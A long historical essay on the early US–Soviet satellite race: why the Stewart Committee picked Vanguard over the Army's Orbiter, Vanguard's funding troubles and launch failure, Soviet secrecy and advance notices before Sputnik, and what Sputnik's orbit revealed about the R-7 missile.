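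The Navy also got a second hearing. Milton Rosen, who had run the Viking program, adopted the stronger third stage that the committee had suggested, though this meant a lighter satellite. He also shortened the schedule from his own estimate of thirty months to eighteen, which the Glenn L. Martin Company, the builder of the Viking, thought would be enough. He did so against his better judgment because, as he put it, "we were fighting for our lives" against a competitor who promised the same. He attached letters and telegrams from four manufacturers to support the shorter schedule.

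This seems to have decided the matter. The Army's best argument had been speed, and the two plans were now about equally fast on paper, so the Navy's better satellite counted for more. The committee kept to its earlier choice, and on 9 September the Defense Department formally put the Navy in charge.

### Did Vanguard win because it looked civilian?

The laboratory's staff were surprised to have won, and the Army's supporters were furious. An official of the National Academy later blamed von Braun's "lousy presentation". Many scientists assumed that the Redstone had lost because it was a secret weapon, but NASA found that the committee barely discussed secrecy, because its members had known from the start that the guidance and control of any launch vehicle would be classified. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America’s First Satellite Launch* gives a similar explanation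 that is still common, that the committee thought Orbiter likelier to succeed but couldn't ignore its links to Nazi weapons and the American military. Stewart recalled in 1960 that some members disliked using a descendant of the V-2, but said this had little effect on the majority.

In 1985, after the government had declassified National Security Council papers, Walter McDougall, whose history of the space age won a Pulitzer Prize, inferred that the need for a legal precedent for overflight had heavily influenced the committee's decision and perhaps settled it in advance. There is a good case for this. RAND had long advised the country to establish a right of overflight before it launched reconnaissance satellites, as Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* recounts. Launching a satellite on a ballistic missile would have given Moscow an easy reason to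 protest. Quarles, who appointed the committee and issued its instructions, understood all this. He didn't need to tell the members about overflight, because they could be expected to choose the research rocket for their own reasons if he told them to consider only science and stay clear of missiles. Some of them apparently did hope that a laboratory staffed by civilians would make the project seem less military.

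Neufeld went through the committee's papers and concluded that overflight had little or no influence on the decision. His best evidence is that on 16 August Quarles tried to put the first American satellite on an Army missile, even though he already had a five-to-two vote for the civilian-looking rocket and could simply have accepted it. Quarles was the official most committed to the overflight precedent, and he evidently did not believe that a Redstone would ruin it. The closeness of the vote also makes it hard to believe that anyone had fixed the outcome.

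The secrecy of NSC 5520 may still have affected the choice in a way McDougall did not propose. The Council's paper put great weight on being first, which was Orbiter's strong point, but Quarles's advisers had not read it when they judged the rockets. They knew the Soviet Union had set up a commission on space travel, and Simon reminded them of the race, but they were under instructions to leave politics out.

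NASA's historians do not name the two men who followed the majority. Since Stewart and Furnas were the minority, the two must be among Lauritsen, Kaplan, Porter, Clement and Rosser. Kaplan, a geophysicist, is the most likely to have disclaimed any knowledge of missiles, but that is a guess. NASA traces the rumor that McMath would have voted for Orbiter to a 1961 book by Kurt Stehling, a Vanguard engineer. Much of the other evidence about the vote comes from letters and interviews that the members gave between 1960 and 1968, when they already knew how Vanguard had turned out.

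McDougall also suggested that the administration knowingly risked letting the Soviet Union go first, since a Soviet satellite would establish the same principle. Few historians have accepted this, because there is no direct evidence for it. The Space Review's *Sputnik’s effect on Vanguard* argues against it, citing Vanguard engineers who remembered working at full speed throughout. Their memories show only that nobody told them to slow down, not what the White House was willing to risk.

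### A civilian project under military management

The National Academy wanted a satellite program that was civilian in practice. The physicist Merle Tuve had warned at a meeting of its IGY committee in May 1955 that the project would entangle the Academy in military security rules and prevent the free exchange of data, but his colleagues overruled him. At a dinner in July 1956, Porter, who now chaired the Academy's satellite panel, and officials of the Navy, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation agreed to think of Vanguard as an IGY project with which the Defense Department was cooperating. The only written record of the agreement was a letter from Porter to Kaplan. NASA points out that the agreement changed little, because the Defense Department still controlled the most expensive and difficult part of the work.

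Vanguard's project director at the Naval Research Laboratory, the astronomer John Hagen, was a civilian, but he answered to the Office of Naval Research and the officials above it. At the end of August 1955, the laboratory and Martin agreed to classify most of the rocket's components as "Confidential", even though its predecessor, the Viking, had been sold openly. The Defense Department's security reviewers had to clear every public statement. Army engineers built tracking stations, and the Air Force offered staff and equipment for others on Pacific islands. Porter's panel insisted that all the operators at the optical stations be civilians, so that other countries would not suspect the United States of using the IGY for military purposes.

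Vanguard also needed a military launching site. The laboratory ruled out White Sands, because spent stages might fall on populated areas, and turned to the Air Force's missile range at Cape Canaveral in Florida. Investigators found only one launching facility there that they could adapt, the Redstone's, and the Army refused to share it. NASA's *Getting the Launch Program Started* describes months of negotiation over money, space and safety rules, in which the laboratory had no high priority to help it. The contractor, Martin, also had missile work. Days after signing the first Vanguard contract in September 1955, it won the contract for the body of the Titan ICBM. Martin sent many of its most experienced Viking engineers to Denver to work on Titan, which needed about 1,000 designers and engineers, compared with some 300 for Vanguard.

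The project was separate from missile work mainly in that it had lower priority. Military officials supervised it and restricted what it could publish, but they did not give it the privileges of a weapons program.

The laboratory raised its cost estimate for Vanguard to $28.8 million the day before the Defense Department announced the award. By June 1956 the Pentagon expected to spend about $63 million on six launches but had authority to spend only $21 million. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, gave Eisenhower options that included canceling the program, and Eisenhower decided to continue with the six. The scientists had wanted twelve, because they doubted that they could find and track every satellite and feared that fewer attempts would yield too little data. Congress had already granted money for the other six launches, and the Pentagon now asked to use it for the first six. The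 Academy's panel gave up $5.8 million that summer, under protest, and another $5.5 million in October.

When the estimate reached $110 million in the spring of 1957, Wilson objected to paying. According to the minutes of the National Security Council, he argued that the satellite was pure research, because the government had promised to give the results to the whole world, and that he could not properly describe it as vital to national security. Describing the satellite this way had made it acceptable abroad, but it also gave the Pentagon a reason to neglect it. In 2008 recollections quoted in The Space Review, Martin Votaw, who worked on the satellite, described a memo of 2 October 1957 that ended paid overtime after that Friday, the day Sputnik was launched.

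### The explosion and the Army's return

On 9 October 1957 the White House announced that Vanguard would launch a small test satellite in December. Hagen had just explained to Eisenhower that this rocket, TV-3, would be the first complete Vanguard to fly and that reaching orbit would be "a bonus". Its second stage had never flown. The announcement was accurate, but newspapers presented the planned test as America's promised answer to Sputnik, and reporters came to Florida from as far away as Europe.

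The first launch attempt, on 4 December, was postponed. At the National Security Council the next day, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked officials to stop announcing the day, hour and minute of a launch before the satellite was in orbit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 347th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He said the delay had made the country a laughing-stock. According to the minutes reproduced by NASA, Quarles answered that the announcements followed from the philosophy behind the scientific program, but conceded that perhaps the philosophy should change.

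On 6 December TV-3 rose about four feet, lost thrust after two seconds, fell back and exploded. The four-pound satellite landed clear of the fire with its transmitters still working. Martin blamed low pressure in the fuel tank for a bad engine start. General Electric, which had made the engine, blamed a loose fuel line and said that Martin's crew had been using the lines as ladders. Rosen privately thought that nobody could determine the cause, but he accepted Martin's account to end the argument. General Electric raised the minimum tank pressure by thirty percent, and the engine started without trouble in the next fourteen firings.

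By then the Army was back in the program. Von Braun's group had kept Orbiter's design in use by adapting it to test missile nose cones, and called the result Jupiter C. On 20 September 1956 one of these rockets, carrying a dummy fourth stage, reached an altitude of 682 miles and came down 3,350 miles away. According to Popular Science, a live fourth stage could have put a satellite into orbit, a year before Sputnik. The Army twice asked to prepare a satellite as a backup for Vanguard, and the Defense Department twice refused. In the summer of 1957 General John Medaris stopped the nose-cone tests early and set aside nine of the rockets for what he called "other and more spectacular purposes".

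When the news of Sputnik arrived, Medaris and von Braun were entertaining Neil McElroy, the incoming secretary of defense. Von Braun told him that they could launch a satellite in sixty days, and Medaris corrected this to ninety. Medaris then put his staff to work without authority and worried about how to hide the spending. He did not know that Eisenhower had ordered the Army's preparations on 8 October. The formal instruction did not come until 8 November. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* notes that Vanguard's managers resented it, because the government had handicapped them for two years by keeping satellites separate from missiles and had then dropped the rule within weeks. Hagen and the Navy's research chief told Senate investigators that the rule had been meant to protect the missile program from delay.

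The Army launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the formal instruction. NASA's historians think it "highly probable" that the United States would have been first into orbit if the Stewart Committee had chosen Orbiter. The September 1956 flight is good evidence for that. But the Army developed Jupiter C with the priority given to missiles, and as an IGY satellite launcher it might have had to wait for money and launching space, as Vanguard did.

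Explorer 1 relied on the Naval Research Laboratory's tracking network, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory fitted it with an experiment designed for Vanguard. This arrangement was close to the combination Quarles had argued for in August 1955. Vanguard 1 followed on 17 March 1958, thirty months after the Navy received the job, which was the time Rosen had first estimated.

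## What the Soviet Union announced about its satellite and what it hid

Mostly different people worked on the public and secret sides of the Soviet satellite project. Between April 1955 and August 1957, scientists from the Academy of Sciences repeatedly told conferences and newspapers that their country would launch a satellite. Sergei Korolev's missile bureau secretly built the satellite and the R-7 rocket that would carry it, while party leaders and defense officials decided when to launch and how much the scientists could say. Sputnik still surprised most people in the West, partly because the scientists' announcements gave so little information.

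### The people on each side

The best-known spokesman was Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics. In the autumn of 1954 the Academy set up a commission on "interplanetary communications", meaning space travel, and made Sedov its chairman. The commission collected ideas for experiments but had no authority over rockets. Siddiqi writes that none of its members had direct contact with the missile program. That seems too strong, because Sedov's deputy was Mikhail Tikhonravov, who designed satellites at a secret military institute and had known Korolev for decades.

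The Soviet IGY committee was a separate body led by the metallurgist Ivan Bardin. It had little to do with the satellite until the end of 1956, when it brought in Anatolii Blagonravov, one of Korolev's supporters. The scientists who shaped the satellite belonged to another Academy commission, led by the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh. That commission chose the instruments and worked directly with Korolev.

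A secret, temporary body called the State Commission supervised the R-7's test flights, and Korolev needed its consent to launch. Its chairman, Vasilii Riabikov, also headed the government committee in charge of strategic missiles. According to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, Riabikov was arguably as important to Sputnik as Korolev, yet he hardly appears in the histories.

### From Korolev's proposal to the simple satellite

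On 26 May 1954, six days after the government ordered the R-7, Korolev sent the minister for the defense industry a report by Tikhonravov on an artificial satellite and asked for permission to begin exploratory work. According to the Wilson Center's *New Sources on Sputnik*, Tikhonravov called the rocket only "article R", even in this secret report. In August the government allowed some theoretical study.

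The White House announcement of 29 July 1955 gave Korolev a better argument for a satellite. A week later, in *Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev* (1955), the three men told the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that the R-7 could launch a satellite of 1.5 to 2 tons in 1957–58. They put the cost at up to 250 million rubles, not counting the rocket. Alongside research on the atmosphere and cosmic rays they listed "photoreconnaissance of territory" for making accurate maps, so spying was part of the Soviet case for a satellite too. They added that the government could, "if necessary", regard the R-7's development as preparation for the satellite. They did not explain when this might be necessary, but it looks like an offer of scientific cover for the missile.

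On 8 August the Presidium, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, approved the idea. Its short decree, the CPSU Central Committee's *On the Creation of an Artificial Satellite of the Earth* (1955), also ordered a draft statement for the press. Korolev and the two officials submitted one within two days, but on 18 August the Presidium rejected it as "unacceptable". Soviet leaders had considered announcing their satellite within weeks of the American announcement, but did not officially confirm it for another thirteen months.

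The military was less enthusiastic. At a meeting on 30 August, Aleksandr Mrykin, an artillery officer responsible for acquiring missiles, told Korolev that the satellite would have to wait until the R-7 had finished its tests. Later that day Korolev told scientists at the Academy that he hoped to begin launching between April and July 1957, before the IGY opened. He treated the IGY mainly as a deadline, because a launch just before it would beat any American satellite that kept to the published dates.

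The formal decree, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On the Creation of 'Object D'* (1956), followed on 30 January. It attached "great scientific and defense importance" to a satellite of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms, with 200 to 300 kilograms of instruments. The Academy would direct the research, the Ministry of the Defense Industry would build the satellite and the Ministry of Defense would launch it. The research program listed photography of the Earth's surface under astronomy. The decree also made the KGB, the ministries and the Academy responsible for ensuring that work on the satellite did not expose the R-7.

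By the autumn of 1956 Object D was late because its instruments were behind schedule and the R-7's engines had performed slightly below what was needed to lift it in ground tests. Korolev then heard that the United States had tried to launch a satellite from Florida in September and failed. This was a garbled report of the Army's Jupiter C flight, which carried no satellite. Siddiqi (2007), in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*, notes that the Army had not announced the flight and that the news leaked out within a week. The mistaken report pushed Korolev to hurry, and an open account of the flight might have prevented the mistake.

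Tikhonravov suggested a far lighter satellite with little more than radio transmitters and batteries. Keldysh objected because he had committed the Academy's scientists to Object D and would have to tell them it would not fly first. One of Korolev's engineers called the new sphere "nonsense and a disgrace to the design bureau". Korolev won the argument by warning the government about the Americans. On 15 February 1957 the Presidium approved two launches of the simple satellite, to follow one or two successful flights of the R-7.

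Korolev still needed the State Commission to approve a launch. When he asked after the R-7's first success in August 1957, several members had never heard of the simple satellite and thought they were waiting for Object D. They protested that the factories had too much other work. Korolev then proposed asking the Presidium whether the Soviet Union should be first into space. No member wanted to be responsible for losing that race, so the commission agreed on condition that a second R-7 flew successfully. It also helped that engineers had to redesign the missile's warhead container, because the military could meanwhile test the rest of the rocket with a satellite on top.

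### What a scientist could say abroad

Bardin's delegates had meanwhile been attending IGY meetings without permission to discuss any of this. On 4 July 1956 Bardin (1956) explained the difficulty in a top-secret letter, *Note of Academician I. P. Bardin to N. S. Khrushchev*. The IGY's leaders kept asking about Soviet rockets and satellites, citing Sedov's own remarks to the press. The Soviet delegates "naturally declined" to answer, which bewildered foreign journalists and brought more questions. Bardin was acting president of the Academy, but he had failed to settle the matter at lower levels and had to ask the leader of the party what his colleagues could say at a scientific conference.

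The editor's notes to Bardin's letter show that Khrunichev and Riabikov, two of the officials who had proposed the satellite, responded by sending recommendations to the Presidium on 30 July. On 24 August, less than three weeks before the conference that Bardin was worried about, the Presidium allowed the Academy to take part in international meetings and to report "in general form" on scientific research with satellites. So defense officials drafted the rule that the party adopted.

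Korolev also wanted publicity. In July 1956 he told his fellow designers that "major scientists", rather than the people doing the work, should present the project at international conferences. This protected the missile engineers, but it meant that foreigners would always hear about the satellite from someone not closely involved in it.

The party relaxed the rule a little when it approved the simple satellite. In the CPSU Central Committee's *On Measures Connected with Carrying out the International Geophysical Year* (1957), the Presidium permitted the Academy to recruit astronomers and radio amateurs openly and to publish articles on satellite research and observation. The articles could contain nothing about the carrier rocket, and Keldysh's commission had to examine them before publication. The Americans had adopted almost the same policy in NSC 5520, which made the satellite public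 but kept the means of launching it classified. In practice the Soviet authorities were much stricter, because they also withheld the launch site, the schedule and the names of the engineers.

### The advance notices

A Moscow evening newspaper published the first notice on 16 April 1955, reporting that Sedov's commission existed and that one of its immediate tasks was to organize work on "an automatic laboratory for scientific research in space". The article did not mention that the commission had no power to build anything or that the government had not approved a satellite. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* picked up the story, and American readers took it as evidence of a Soviet race to launch. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) counts the resulting anxiety among the lesser reasons Eisenhower decided to announce an American satellite. In an interview with Fordham University,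 Siddiqi says Korolev used American newspaper stories about a Soviet satellite to support his appeal of 5 August, and calls this "a circular argument".

Sedov gave the second notice on 2 August 1955, at an astronautical congress in Copenhagen. After the congress president reported the American plan, Sedov invited about fifty journalists to the Soviet embassy. He told them that a launch would be possible within two years, that the satellite could be larger than the American one, and that they could expect "the Soviet project" in the comparatively near future. He gave no date or details of the rocket, and he left the Americans unsure whether the satellite would be part of the IGY. NASA's caption to a photograph of the occasion identifies two of the men with him as members of Soviet State Security.

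Harford, in *Korolev's Triple Play*, thinks Sedov was speculating, because there was no official decision yet. Siddiqi suspects that Moscow prompted him to speak. Sedov spoke of a Soviet project six days before the Presidium approved one. A month later, when the IGY's working group on rockets and satellites met in Brussels, the Soviet Union sent two observers who said nothing.

Lloyd Berkner, who now coordinated rockets and satellites for the IGY, arranged a symposium at Barcelona in September 1956, partly to get the Russians to talk about their plans. The Soviet committee requested visas for two physicists who worked on upper-atmosphere rockets, Boris Mirtov and Sergei Poloskov, but neither came. On 11 September Bardin made the first official commitment, confirming that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite for the IGY. Under the "general form" rule he could say little more. The Americans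 proposed that every IGY satellite use the radio frequency chosen for theirs. Bardin's small delegation, which had trouble with the language, made no comment, and the Americans could easily have mistaken silence for consent. In December Poloskov went to Paris, where he read a paper on Soviet research rockets that caused a sensation.

In June 1957 the geologist Vladimir Belousov brought CSAGI the long-awaited written outline of the Soviet rocket and satellite program. The Americans had demanded a written plan before they would agree to a special conference on the subject. Richard Porter, the chairman of the American satellite panel, listed twelve points on his copy under the heading "They have not said:- and we have", including the launch sites, the tracking systems and the instruments. His complaint was fair, although the Americans had classified most of Vanguard's components.

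Soviet newspapers and magazines said more about the launch date that month, but disagreed about it. On 2 June the *New York Times* reported on its front page that Aleksandr Nesmeianov, the Academy's president, had said the rocket and instruments were ready. Nine days later it quoted him as expecting a launch "literally within the next few months". Evgenii Fedorov, a meteorologist on the IGY committee, then told the paper only that the satellite would fly before the end of 1958. He described an orbit quite unlike the planned one. Fedorov decided which scientific information journalists could publish, but *The Space Review* says he knew very little about the satellite.

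The most practical notice came in the June, July and August issues of *Radio*, a magazine for Soviet radio amateurs with a circulation of about 200,000. The articles explained how a satellite might move and how its signals would travel through the ionosphere, and gave the frequencies, about 20 and 40 megahertz. They did not describe the satellite or the rocket, or give the launch date. One contributor, V. M. Vakhnin, had also designed a radar reflector for the part of the rocket that would follow Sputnik into orbit, so at least one person from the secret program was writing for the public. Western specialists on the Soviet Union missed the articles.

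Bardin sent the frequencies directly to the Americans in mid-August. His letter reached Washington about six weeks before a conference on rockets and satellites opened there on 30 September, but nobody passed them on to Porter's panel, which urgently needed them. Historians have never found out why. The panel's members learned at the conference that the Soviet satellite would not use the American frequency, and they had only days left to adapt their receivers.

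Korolev was following the same conference through cables from the Soviet embassy, and he too misread it. The program included a paper by John Hagen, Vanguard's director, on a satellite over the planet, and Korolev concluded that Hagen would announce a secret American launch. The KGB found no sign of one, but Korolev still moved Sputnik's launch two days earlier, to 4 October.

### Who discounted the notices and who did not

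A skeptic would have been right to doubt the notices of April and early August 1955, because the satellite Sedov was talking about had not yet been approved. The later notices described a real project but looked much like the earlier ones. They never named Korolev, and they were easy to miss among the several hundred articles on space travel that the Soviet popular press published between 1953 and 1957. Nesmeianov expected a launch within months, while Fedorov promised only that one would take place before the end of 1958, and nobody outside the secret program could tell which man was better informed.

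Low expectations of Soviet technology probably also mattered, though the evidence for them is largely the shock after the launch. When Moscow announced a successful ICBM test in late August 1957, the few Western commentators who noticed mostly dismissed the claim. But even a careful reader would have struggled with the notices, because the most useful facts were in a Russian hobby magazine and in a letter that nobody in Washington had passed on.

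American intelligence did better, as the forecasts collected in Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017) show. In September 1954 Richard Bissell of the CIA thought a small satellite "almost certainly feasible" within three years and judged the United States and the Soviet Union about equally capable. A national estimate of December 1955 gave 1958 as the date by which the Soviet Union could orbit a "relatively uninstrumented vehicle". The next month the CIA's scientific office thought a launch possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if Moscow spared no effort. According to another national estimate, in March 1957, the Soviets could launch a satellite before the end of the year.

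Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's journal, present this as an intelligence success. They distinguish knowing that an event is coming from knowing its date, and the record supports their claim of success at the first. But the estimate of December 1955 was partly lucky. Korolev was then planning a satellite of more than a ton, full of instruments, and a simpler one flew first only because the larger satellite, Object D, fell behind schedule. The estimates were also secret, so they did not prepare the public. James Killian, whose panel had proposed a scientific satellite in 1955, later wrote that Americans knew little about their own country's projects either, and that this added to their alarm.

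Some American scientists came closer to the launch date because they expected a satellite on 17 September 1957, the centenary of the birth of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory. At the Washington conference they asked their Soviet guests why the anniversary had passed without a launch. Korolev had hoped to launch that day. Instead he gave a speech in Moscow, predicting satellite launches "in the nearest future" to an audience that did not know what his job was. On the morning of 4 October the *New York Times* carried a front-page report of a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's IGY rockets, but the report did not mention an imminent satellite.

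### The announcement and the missing names

Officials had written the launch announcement in September. Riabikov and Rudnev (1957), in *Note of V. M. Riabikov, K. N. Rudnev, and Others*, advised the party to release it only after the satellite had completed an orbit. If the satellite circled the Earth once and then fell, they wanted to announce that too, because it would show that the rocket could reach any point on the globe. They expected the rocket's central section to enter orbit as well, and warned that pieces of it might survive the fall and land anywhere between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south. They considered the danger to people very small and recommended saying that the satellite would burn up completely. Their calculations supported this, but their draft didn't mention that pieces of the rocket might reach the ground.

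*Pravda* printed the news on 5 October in a modest front-page column that gave the satellite's size, weight and radio frequencies. The next day, after the editors had seen the foreign reaction, the story filled most of the front page. Because the engineers' names were secret, the lead item was a message of congratulation from Joseph Kaplan, the chairman of the American IGY committee.

Korolev had published under his own name before Sputnik. Afterwards, newspapers called him the Chief Designer, new editions of rocket histories left him out, and encyclopedias listed him as the head of a laboratory at an unspecified institute. In December 1957 *Pravda* ran an article he wrote on space research and signed it "Professor K. Sergeyev". Khrushchev said the secrecy protected the country and the engineers' lives, and promised to publish their names eventually.

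## What Sputnik revealed about Soviet missiles

The Soviet government kept Sputnik's rocket secret but published the satellite's weight, speed and height. A foreign physicist could use those figures to calculate the rocket's minimum power and see that it was enough to send a warhead to the United States. The Soviets had claimed this ability five weeks earlier, when they announced a successful missile test, but few in the West had taken the claim seriously.

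### The R-7 tests and the August announcement

The R-7 was a cluster of five rockets. The central one burned for almost five minutes, and the four around it burned for about two and then dropped away. Early in 1957 Korolev's engineers twice fired a complete cluster on a test stand. That April, *Memorandum from V. M. Riabikov and S. P. Korolev* (1957) reported to Khrushchev that the engines had produced 398 tons of thrust and that the launch range was ready.

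The first R-7 to fly exploded 104 seconds after takeoff on 15 May. Riabikov, Nedelin and colleagues (1957) reported to the party's Central Committee that they would have to work through about 20 kilometers of film of the rocket's readings to find the cause. In June a second rocket failed to leave the pad in three attempts, and on 12 July a third broke up after 33 seconds. The fourth, on 21 August, flew 6,500 kilometers to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific coast. But the container meant to protect its warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometers above the target, and another disintegrated on the next flight, on 7 September.

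The Soviet news agency TASS announced the August flight on the 26th, and *Pravda* printed the text on its second page the next day. According to TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), the tests "completely bore out" the design, and rockets could now reach "any region of the globe". TASS gave no range, date, launch site or payload, and did not mention the broken container. The announcement also reported a series of nuclear tests and blamed the West for the failure of disarmament talks, so it was easy to dismiss as propaganda. According to a news report in Papers Past's *Spectacular Success*, US Army Secretary Wilber Brucker told reporters in Miami that the Soviet wording suggested a research vehicle far from being a usable weapon, and he was right.

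American intelligence agencies could not check the claim. Their radar in Turkey followed missiles from an older Soviet range, Kapustin Yar, but *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) finds that they could not track launches from the R-7's range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. They learned of the first successful test from TASS and of the second from a remark Khrushchev made to the French politician Édouard Daladier. In the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (18 September 1957), analysts accepted that both flights had probably taken place, but their only evidence of the missile's range and accuracy was the Soviet statements and the length of the test range, about 3,500 nautical miles.

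### From orbital speed to missile range

A satellite in orbit was much better evidence, because anyone with a suitable receiver could confirm that it was there. The speed of a circular orbit depends only on the distance *r* from the Earth's center:

v = √(GM/r)

Here G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth, and their product is about 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 230 kilometers, *r* is about 6,600 kilometers and the speed is 7.8 kilometers per second. Sputnik's orbit was an ellipse that rose to 947 kilometers, so at its lowest point the satellite had to move slightly faster, at about 8.0. TASS announced the same figure. (The Space Review gives 7.78 kilometers per second when the engine stopped, presumably measured against the ground. The Earth's rotation supplied the other 0.2.)

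A missile can go more slowly because its path only has to reach the target. Its speed at launch depends on the length of the ellipse it follows, and a shorter ellipse needs less speed. The shortest one that joins two points on the surface and has the Earth's center as a focus is R(1 + sin(φ/2)) long, where R is the Earth's radius and φ is the angle between the points as seen from the center. The least speed that will reach the target is therefore given by:

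v² = (GM/R) × 2 sin(φ/2) ÷ (1 + sin(φ/2))

The formula gives 6.8 kilometers per second for a target 8,000 kilometers away, or 72 degrees around the Earth. It gives 7.2 for 5,500 nautical miles, the range that American analysts used for an ICBM, and 7.9 for a target on the opposite side of the world, which is the speed of a circular orbit at ground level. These figures leave out air resistance and the Earth's rotation, but they show why a rocket that can put an object into orbit can also send it to any point on the globe.

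The same rocket can also throw a warhead much heavier than the satellite it can orbit. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 3 kilometers per second, a fair value for kerosene and liquid oxygen. If the last stage can stop at 6.8 kilometers per second instead of the 7.8 needed for orbit, the same fuel can push about 1.4 times the final weight, which is the empty stage plus its payload. The empty stage gets no heavier, so the whole increase can go to the warhead. A stage that weighs six tons empty and can orbit half a ton could throw a warhead of about three tons.

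### What the weights revealed

Sputnik 1 weighed nearly nine times as much as the satellite Vanguard's engineers planned to launch, and the next two Sputniks were far heavier. The weights below for the first two Sputniks and Explorer 1 come from The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper.

| Satellite | Launched | Weight in pounds | Multiple of the planned Vanguard satellite (21.5 pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
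| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 184 | 9 |
| Sputnik 2 | 3 November 1957 | 1,120 | 52 |
| Explorer 1 | 31 January 1958 | 31 | 1.4 |
| Vanguard 1 | 17 March 1958 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Sputnik 3 | 15 May 1958 | 2,926 | 136 |

On the night of the launch, James Van Allen used Sputnik 1's weight to estimate the size of the Soviet rocket. He was in the eastern Pacific aboard the USS *Glacier*, bound for Antarctica. *Communicating Science in the Sputnik Era* (Walsh, 2001) prints his log, in which he wrote "Wow!" after "83.6 kilograms". Later he divided Sputnik's 184 pounds by the 22 pounds of Vanguard's satellite and concluded that the Soviet rocket must be about nine times as heavy as the Vanguard rocket, if it was equally efficient. He also noted the accuracy of its guidance. The next figure is printed as "100 times gross launching weight", but he probably wrote "tons", since the Vanguard rocket weighed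 about ten tons at takeoff.

He estimated the life of the batteries in a similar way. If they made up 150 pounds of the satellite and the transmitter radiated ten watts, they would last about 300 hours, or nearly two weeks. Anatolii Blagonravov, the leading Soviet delegate at the IGY conference in Washington, told his colleagues the next morning to expect about two weeks.

The rocket weighed nearly 273 tons, according to The Space Review, much more than Van Allen had estimated. He had scaled up from Vanguard, which would be carrying about as much as it could lift, whereas Korolev had put a light satellite on a rocket designed for a heavy warhead. The same method gives almost 1,400 tons for Sputnik 3's rocket, five times too much, because Vanguard lifted very little for its size. A satellite's weight is a poor guide to the size of its rocket, but it sets a minimum for what the rocket can carry.

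After Sputnik 2, American analysts used the satellite's announced weight to calculate that its rocket, as a missile, could deliver a 2,000-pound warhead over 5,500 nautical miles. In March, as David notes, the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union could have a prototype ready in 1960–61 that would carry 1,500 pounds over that distance. The rocket was more powerful than they had expected, and it was already flying.

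### What an orbit could not prove

Unlike Sputnik, a warhead must survive its return through the atmosphere. At 6.8 kilometers per second, it carries about 23 megajoules of energy per kilogram, more than five times what a kilogram of TNT releases, and it must lose much of that energy in the air without burning up. Soviet engineers had not solved this problem when Sputnik was launched, which was partly why they had a missile to spare for it. The launch nevertheless convinced Americans that the Soviet Union had a finished weapon.

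The orbit was also weak evidence of missile accuracy. An error of one degree in heading would have put Sputnik into a slightly different but equally useful orbit. The same error would put a warhead about 100 kilometers to one side of a target 8,000 kilometers away. An error in speed matters as much. A fault made Sputnik's rocket burn too much kerosene, so the main engine stopped a second early and the satellite's highest point was 80 to 90 kilometers lower than planned. A speed shortfall of just over 20 meters per second would account for that difference, and would make a warhead fired at a target 8,000 kilometers away land 90 to 100 kilometers short.

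Foreigners could not judge the R-7's reliability either, because they saw only its success. Sputnik's launch nearly failed when one of the four side rockets was slow to reach full thrust and the R-7 began to tilt before the engine caught up.

A single launch also did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had or could use in a war. The Sputnik launch crew, which was not hurrying, began fueling almost twenty hours before takeoff, and the liquid oxygen kept evaporating until the last minutes. A force of such rockets would have been an easy target on the ground. The Soviet military built very few launch sites for the R-7, which Western analysts called the SS-6. In an intelligence estimate of October 1963, published by the State Department, American analysts counted only four launchers, all at one complex. By then a later missile, the SS-7, made up most of the Soviet force.

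### What officials said in private and in public

Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed Sputnik on 10 October. The minutes, National Security Council (1957), show that officials took the rocket seriously but did not believe the balance of power had changed overnight. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the council that the Soviets had combined their missile and satellite programs, which helped explain their speed. He called the launch part of a "trilogy" of propaganda moves, along with the August missile announcement and a recent hydrogen bomb test. Quarles said that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced than the competence with which we had credited them".

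Eisenhower mentioned a report that the published figure for the satellite's weight had a misplaced decimal point. None of the others seemed to doubt the figure. They also discussed a Soviet offer to carry American instruments on a future Sputnik. Quarles wanted to "find a good reason to refuse" because American instruments were better and the United States would give away more than it gained.

The Council then turned to American missiles. Eisenhower asked whether officials were still considering a "Manhattan District approach", meaning a single organization like the one that had built the atomic bomb. He had rejected this before, but according to a fuller scan of the same minutes, also National Security Council (1957), he said that they might now have to consider it. But he told everyone who might face Congress or the press to say that the country had a good satellite plan and would stick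 to it.

His own public statements were accurate but had a different emphasis. At a press conference the day before the meeting, he explained that the American satellite and missile programs were separate. After Sputnik 2 he said that satellites "in themselves" had no direct effect on the nation's security, according to Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*. But on both occasions he conceded that the thrust needed to launch a satellite was a sign of Soviet military technology. His point about separate programs was sound, since Vanguard's small payload did not show what the Atlas missile could do, but it was hard to get across when the Soviet Union had used the same rocket as a missile and a satellite launcher.

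None of this should have surprised the National Security Council, because its staff had predicted in NSC 5520 that people would take a satellite as a sign of missile strength. The paper also said satellites would help missile defense, because tracking an object at nearly the speed and height of an ICBM would be good practice.

### Khrushchev's boasts and the missile gap

Soviet leaders do not seem to have planned Sputnik as a display of military power. The Presidium approved the launch on 26 September as one item among many, and *Pravda*'s first report did not mention missiles. But the officials who drafted the announcement had told the party what even one orbit would prove about the rocket's range, and they were content to reveal it. They did not foresee how strongly Americans would react.

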